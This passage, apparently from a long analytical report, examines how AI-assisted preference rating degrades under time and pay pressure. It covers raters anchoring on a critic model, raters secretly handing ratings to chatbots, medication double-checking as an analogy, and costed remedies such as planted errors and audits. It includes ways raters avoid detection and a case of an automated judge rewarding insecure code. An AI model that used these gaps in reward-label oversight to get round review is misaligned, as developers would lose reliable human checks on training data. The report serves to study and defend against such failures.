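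The last step in the table follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the critic is right on 90% of items. Raters accept its correct critiques 95% of the time and follow its wrong ones 59% of the time, as people did in Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles. The supplier scores each rater by how often they agree with a randomly chosen colleague:

score for always copying the critic = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 91.4%

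score for always being right = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 89.6%

When colleagues follow more than half of the wrong critiques, a rater who is always right gets a lower agreement score than one who copies the critiques without reading the answers. If the colleagues judge first and follow only 44% of the wrong critiques, the rater who is always right scores higher, at 91.1% compared with 89.9% for copying.

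Developers have used different standards to choose annotators. OpenAI compared InstructGPT's annotators with its own researchers, which avoids the problem as long as the researchers rate without the critic. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's 2022 team looked for the most prolific workers on Mechanical Turk. When raters have a critic on the screen, choosing them by output would favor those who skip the slow step.

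*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), a study of data work, describes task instructions as a way for clients to impose their view of the world on a dataset. It lists "accuracy" metrics among the things that constrain workers' own judgment. A rater who correctly rejects a critique may therefore look inaccurate if the client's reference answers came from the critic that wrote it.

### What raters report about time and pay

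The best available evidence on time targets comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a joint study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 US data workers employed by 28 suppliers and interviewed 15 of them. Some had an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of this group felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training, and raters who are unsure of themselves are also easier to anchor.

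The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% were paid for that time. At that wage, someone who works 29 paid hours and waits eight unpaid hours earns $11.76 for each hour at the computer. A 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, cited in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, similarly found that about a third of working time was unpaid.

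Piece rates, suppliers that pay only for the estimated time, and the fear of losing the job for exceeding that time can all pressure raters to rush. It is less clear that unpaid waiting does, because a rater on hourly pay who finishes early may just wait longer for the next task, which is a reason to work slowly.

The union has an interest in the survey's result. It represents some of these workers and tested the questionnaire on its own members. It recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. It was also in conflict with GlobalLogic, one of the largest suppliers, which provides raters to Google. In February, Fortune (2025) reported on a complaint that GlobalLogic workers had been illegally silenced over pay. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how common each problem is across the industry. Still,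 many respondents valued the flexible hours and wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved.

Press reports match the survey's findings on speed, though they also rely on workers who chose to talk. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarizes Bloomberg interviews with people who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, at "breakneck speeds" for as little as $14 an hour. Android Authority described a policy change that required Gemini raters who lacked expertise in a topic to rate the parts they understood and note the gap. A developer could use such notes to send those items to a specialist or add an evidence check. Without that follow-up, the rater has little to rely on except the critic.

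Google replied that raters do many kinds of work and don't judge answers only on their content. On pay, it told NPR, in a story carried by KQED, that its suppliers "manage all employment terms". Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, as quoted in *Decoding Alignment*, likewise makes the data work platforms responsible for engaging and managing workers. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation (2025). The same article quoted an organizer's estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. OpenAI told AFP (2025) that it takes appropriate action when its contract terms are breached.

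These replies suggest that a developer can require a judge-first step in its software and never learn that the supplier's time target makes it impossible to do properly. The developer designs the rating screen, but the supplier sets the pay and the time target.

Complaining that a safeguard doesn't fit the time allowed may be risky for raters. AFP reported that almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic in September 2025, after several had complained about differences in pay. The timing doesn't prove that the complaints caused the job losses, but it could still discourage other raters from reporting problems with a safeguard.

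Pay can also fall. Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, reports that Mercor, which recruits people to train AI, ended a project that paid $21 an hour and offered its contractors similar work at $16, citing changes in the project's scope. For a comparison that takes one minute, the difference is about eight cents, which would pay for roughly 19 extra seconds at the lower rate. A safeguard of ordinary length therefore costs no more than the kind of pay cut suppliers already make.

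Training raters to use a safeguard also takes time, and some raters may not be paid for it. Clarkson Law Firm has filed class actions against Surge AI and another company over unpaid training time and overtime, among other things. These are allegations, and the firm has a stake in them because it represents the plaintiffs.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that experts such as coders and lawyers earn $150 an hour or more, although their work is also insecure. At $150 an hour, a 14-second judge-first step costs 58 cents per comparison, compared with six cents at $15 an hour, so a manager saves ten times as much by cutting it.

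### Raters who ask another AI

A rater short of time can also hand the whole task to a chatbot. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. All three said that people who review other contractors' work are not allowed to use AI, and two said that contractors had been fired for using it. One admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

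Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting such use, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

These accounts show that some raters used AI, but not how many. One contractor spoke of "tons" of people in a group of thousands, which is too vague to give a rate. The accounts also don't show that time targets were the cause. The contractor who admitted using AI described needing "a little boost" and finding no joy in the work, which sounds at least as much like boredom as hurry.

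A safeguard fails when raters use AI to answer for them, even if they complete every field. In the file-opening comparison, suppose the rater must choose between A and B and give a reason before seeing the critique. The rater pastes both functions into a chatbot, which picks A and writes that B would accept a similarly named folder, and the rater copies this into the form. The critic then raises the same false objection, and the rater keeps the original choice. Both opinions came from AI, possibly from closely related models, and nobody has traced the code, but the developer sees what looks like a human judgment that the critic has independently confirmed.

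A written reason used to be some evidence of effort, because it was hard to produce a sensible one without reading the answers. A chatbot can now write one in seconds, and it can pick out a quotation from the source just as easily. An evidence check still works if the software itself runs the test and shows the result, but the developer can't tell whether anyone considered the result.

Extra raters give limited protection if several of them use the same chatbot. With three raters per item, the chatbot's answer becomes the majority label whenever at least two raters copy it. This happens on about 10% of items if 20% of raters copy the chatbot, and on 35% if 40% do.

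It is difficult to detect when raters use AI. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not to use AI detection tools, which it calls unreliable. Warning signs include repeated words, AI-style punctuation and finishing very quickly. The document also forbids reviewers from telling contractors why they are under suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This precaution is sensible, but it means honest raters who write tidily and work fast can't correct a mistaken impression. Raters who use a chatbot can also avoid seeming too fast by waiting before they submit.

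Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies and admitted either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Random choices average out over many ratings. Deliberately bad choices do more damage per vote, because each one cancels a correct vote, but a check against known answers would expose them quickly. A rater who copies a good chatbot is harder to find, since most of the copied answers are right.

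### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used a similar safeguard for decades. In many of them, a second nurse must check a medicine before a patient receives it. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the drug and dose alone. It is "primed" if the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as what the dose should be. A primed check is similar to a rater reading the critique before judging.

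*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) measured how often nurses follow the double-checking rule and whether errors are less likely when they do. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means errors were less likely in double-checked doses.

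| Measure | Double-check mandatory | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a double-check | 93.5% | 26.3% |
| Odds ratio for an error | 0.89 (range 0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (range 0.54 to 0.95) |

Of the doses that required a check, only 36 (1.0%) had an independent one, 92.5% had a primed one, and 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. Mandatory checks were not significantly associated with fewer or less serious errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, so the primed checks in the mandatory group alone took roughly 350 hours.

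The optional checks were associated with fewer errors. Nurses who choose to check may think harder about what they are doing, or more careful nurses may both check more and make fewer mistakes. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations. It also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking would have worked. The clearest lesson is about record-keeping, since a manager who looked only at signatures would have thought the safeguard was almost always used.

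The reasons nurses give for skipping double-checks seem to apply to raters too. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, time pressure, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the risk was low made nurses less likely to double-check. They also describe how two checkers can each rely on the other and pay less attention. Similarly, a rater may assume that the critic has read the code, while the developer assumes that the rater has.

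*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's units, shows how a safeguard can survive as a formality. Two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine, so primed checking became the practical way to collect both signatures. One nurse saw little point in repeating the process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A rater who has seen a critic be right 40 times in a row could reason the same way.

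Time pressure isn't the only reason people skip parts of a check. In a simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list, though they detected or avoided a median of six of the eight planted errors and hazards. Nearly half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other item. People seem to keep the part of a check that looks most important and drop the rest.

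Experts disagree about what to do next. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices defends the judicious use of independent checks against an earlier review that had found too little evidence that double-checks reduce errors. Zhao and colleagues similarly advise hospitals to require them in riskier situations and to provide the staff and time the checks need.

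*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, appears to contradict that advice. Of the units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs, 69% reported at least five errors a year, compared with 27% of those that double-checked every drug and 38% of those that double-checked none. If checking more drugs explained the difference, the units that checked none should have been the most likely to report that many errors. Units that check only high-risk drugs may treat sicker babies or be more willing to report errors.

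The parallel with labeling is imperfect. A dose has a right answer, nurses aren't paid per check, and the second nurse is checking a colleague instead of a machine. Labeling teams also have a big advantage in that software can hide the critique until the rater has chosen, while a busy ward can't easily stop two nurses from talking. Hiding the critique prevents it from influencing the rater's first judgment, but the rater could still consult another AI or choose without thinking carefully.

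### Remedies and their prices

Each remedy addresses a different step in the decline and adds its own burden. The table gives rough figures for a 60-second comparison. They assume that 2% of items carry a planted error, another 2% have a verified answer, and auditors spend three minutes per item on a further 2%.

| Remedy | Average added time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for the safeguard's time (a 14-second judge-first step) | 14 seconds | Some raters may work slowly |
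| A minimum time of 45 seconds, if a fifth of comparisons would have taken 30 | 3 seconds | Raters can wait without reading |
| Planted wrong critiques | 1.2 seconds | Raters may learn to recognize them |
| Scoring against verified answers | 1.2 seconds | Many preferences have no right answer |
| Audits by people without a production target | 3.6 seconds | Auditors can share raters' blind spots |

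Together, these safeguards add about 23 seconds, or 38%, not counting the work of preparing the planted errors and verified answers. That is too much for a team whose budget allows only the original 60 seconds.

Paying raters for the extra time is the first remedy to try, because the others punish them for a conflict they didn't create. For 100,000 comparisons, the extra 14 seconds each cost about $5,800 at $15 an hour, on top of $25,000 for the ratings. Under piece rates, the developer can cover this by raising the price per label from 25 cents to 31. Money alone may not be enough, since bonuses didn't clearly improve accuracy in Beck and colleagues' experiment, but paying for the extra time removes one reason to skip it.

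Replacing the maximum time with a minimum removes the pressure to go faster and stops raters from going too fast. The minimum mostly affects people who skim, although it also delays quick raters who were right anyway. Keeping both limits would be a mistake because, if careful work takes 50 to 90 seconds, raters given a window of 45 to 60 seconds learn to watch the clock.

Planted errors directly measure how often raters follow a critic's mistakes. The team attaches a wrong critique to an item with a known answer and records how many raters accept it, much as *EduPanel* did with an AI judge's scores. To reliably detect a rise in acceptance from 44% to 59% after a new quota, a team needs about 170 planted ratings before the change and 170 after, which take under six hours in total at one minute each. Writing the critiques takes longer, because they have to be as persuasive as the critic's real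 mistakes. If each one took an expert ten minutes, writing 50 would take more than eight hours, though the team could show each one to several raters.

Planted errors also lose their value if raters tell each other about them. Cox reports that contractors on OpenAI's projects already post examples in shared Slack channels to ask whether they look AI-written, so a suspicious critique could circulate within hours. The team has to keep replacing the planted errors and keep the resulting labels out of the training data. It should also tell raters that some critiques are deliberately wrong, without saying which. This is fairer and gives raters a reason to keep checking, though the measured rate will then be for raters who expect planted errors.

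Verified answers fix the scoring problem. In the example with the 90%-accurate critic, a rater who always copies it scores 90% against verified answers and a perfect rater scores 100%, whatever their colleagues do. But a random set of 50 verified items would contain only about five wrong critiques, so it takes several hundred items to tell a copier from a good rater who makes a few mistakes. With planted errors, it takes far fewer. For comparisons that come down to taste, the team has no verified answer and can only check whether raters' choices shift towards the critic.

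The hospital study shows why auditors should be independent of production. Nurses and their managers had good reason to be satisfied with two signatures, and it took outside observers to find that almost none of the checks were independent. An auditor of preference labels could re-rate items without the critique, watch some sessions live and ask raters to explain a choice aloud. An auditor with a daily quota of reviews would be tempted to just approve the form. Zhao and colleagues found only four studies of softer ways to make nurses follow the rule, such as reminders, training with feedback and barcode records, and the evaluations were limited and inconsistent.

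### The managers' case, and automated judges

Managers may have good reasons to cut safeguards. A label that arrives after a model has finished training can't be used to train it. Most critiques are also right, and speed can be the better choice where raters' errors are independent.

If hurried raters mostly copy the critic, the developer is paying for verdicts it already has, and could save money by using them directly. On some tasks, such as Jain and colleagues' fact-checking, the critic's verdicts would even be more accurate than those of unaided raters.

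Developers have already shifted much of the labeling from people to models. Microsoft's method left only about 6% of the pairs for people to label, and the next table applies that share to a budget for 100,000 one-minute comparisons. It assumes that raters cost $15 an hour and each automated label costs one cent, though the price of a label will vary with the model and the length of the answers.

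| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| People rate everything | $25,000 |
| People rate everything and judge first | $30,800 |
| AI labels everything | $1,000 |
| AI labels everything, and people judge first on 6% | $2,850 |
| The same, with three minutes for each human rating | $5,500 |

Even the last option costs less than a quarter of the first. Automation therefore weakens the argument that safeguards are too expensive, because a developer that needs only 6,000 human ratings can afford to triple the time spent on each one. It may not do so, because the pressure that led it to automate the other 94,000 ratings also applies to these.

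The danger is that an automated judge may share the critic's errors and repeat them every time, whereas a human rater who sees a wrong comment has some chance of resisting it. When 59% of human raters followed the false objection to answer B, the reward model scored the insecure function 0.36 points higher. If an automated judge picks that function in 95% of pairs, the gap grows to 2.9 points. Adding more AI judges helps little if they make the same mistake.

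Hurried raters who copy the critic give little more protection than this, and in the example they cost 25 times as much. It is more useful to compare them with a small group of raters who have enough time, are paid by the hour and see no critique until they have answered. If 1,000 of the 6,000 human ratings go to a random sample of all the pairs, a mistake that affects 1% of the automated labels will appear in the sample about ten times. At three minutes each and $21 an hour, those 1,000 ratings cost $1,050. Keeping raters from consulting a chatbot matters most for these ratings, so supervised sessions may be worth the extra cost here even if the developer can't afford them elsewhere.
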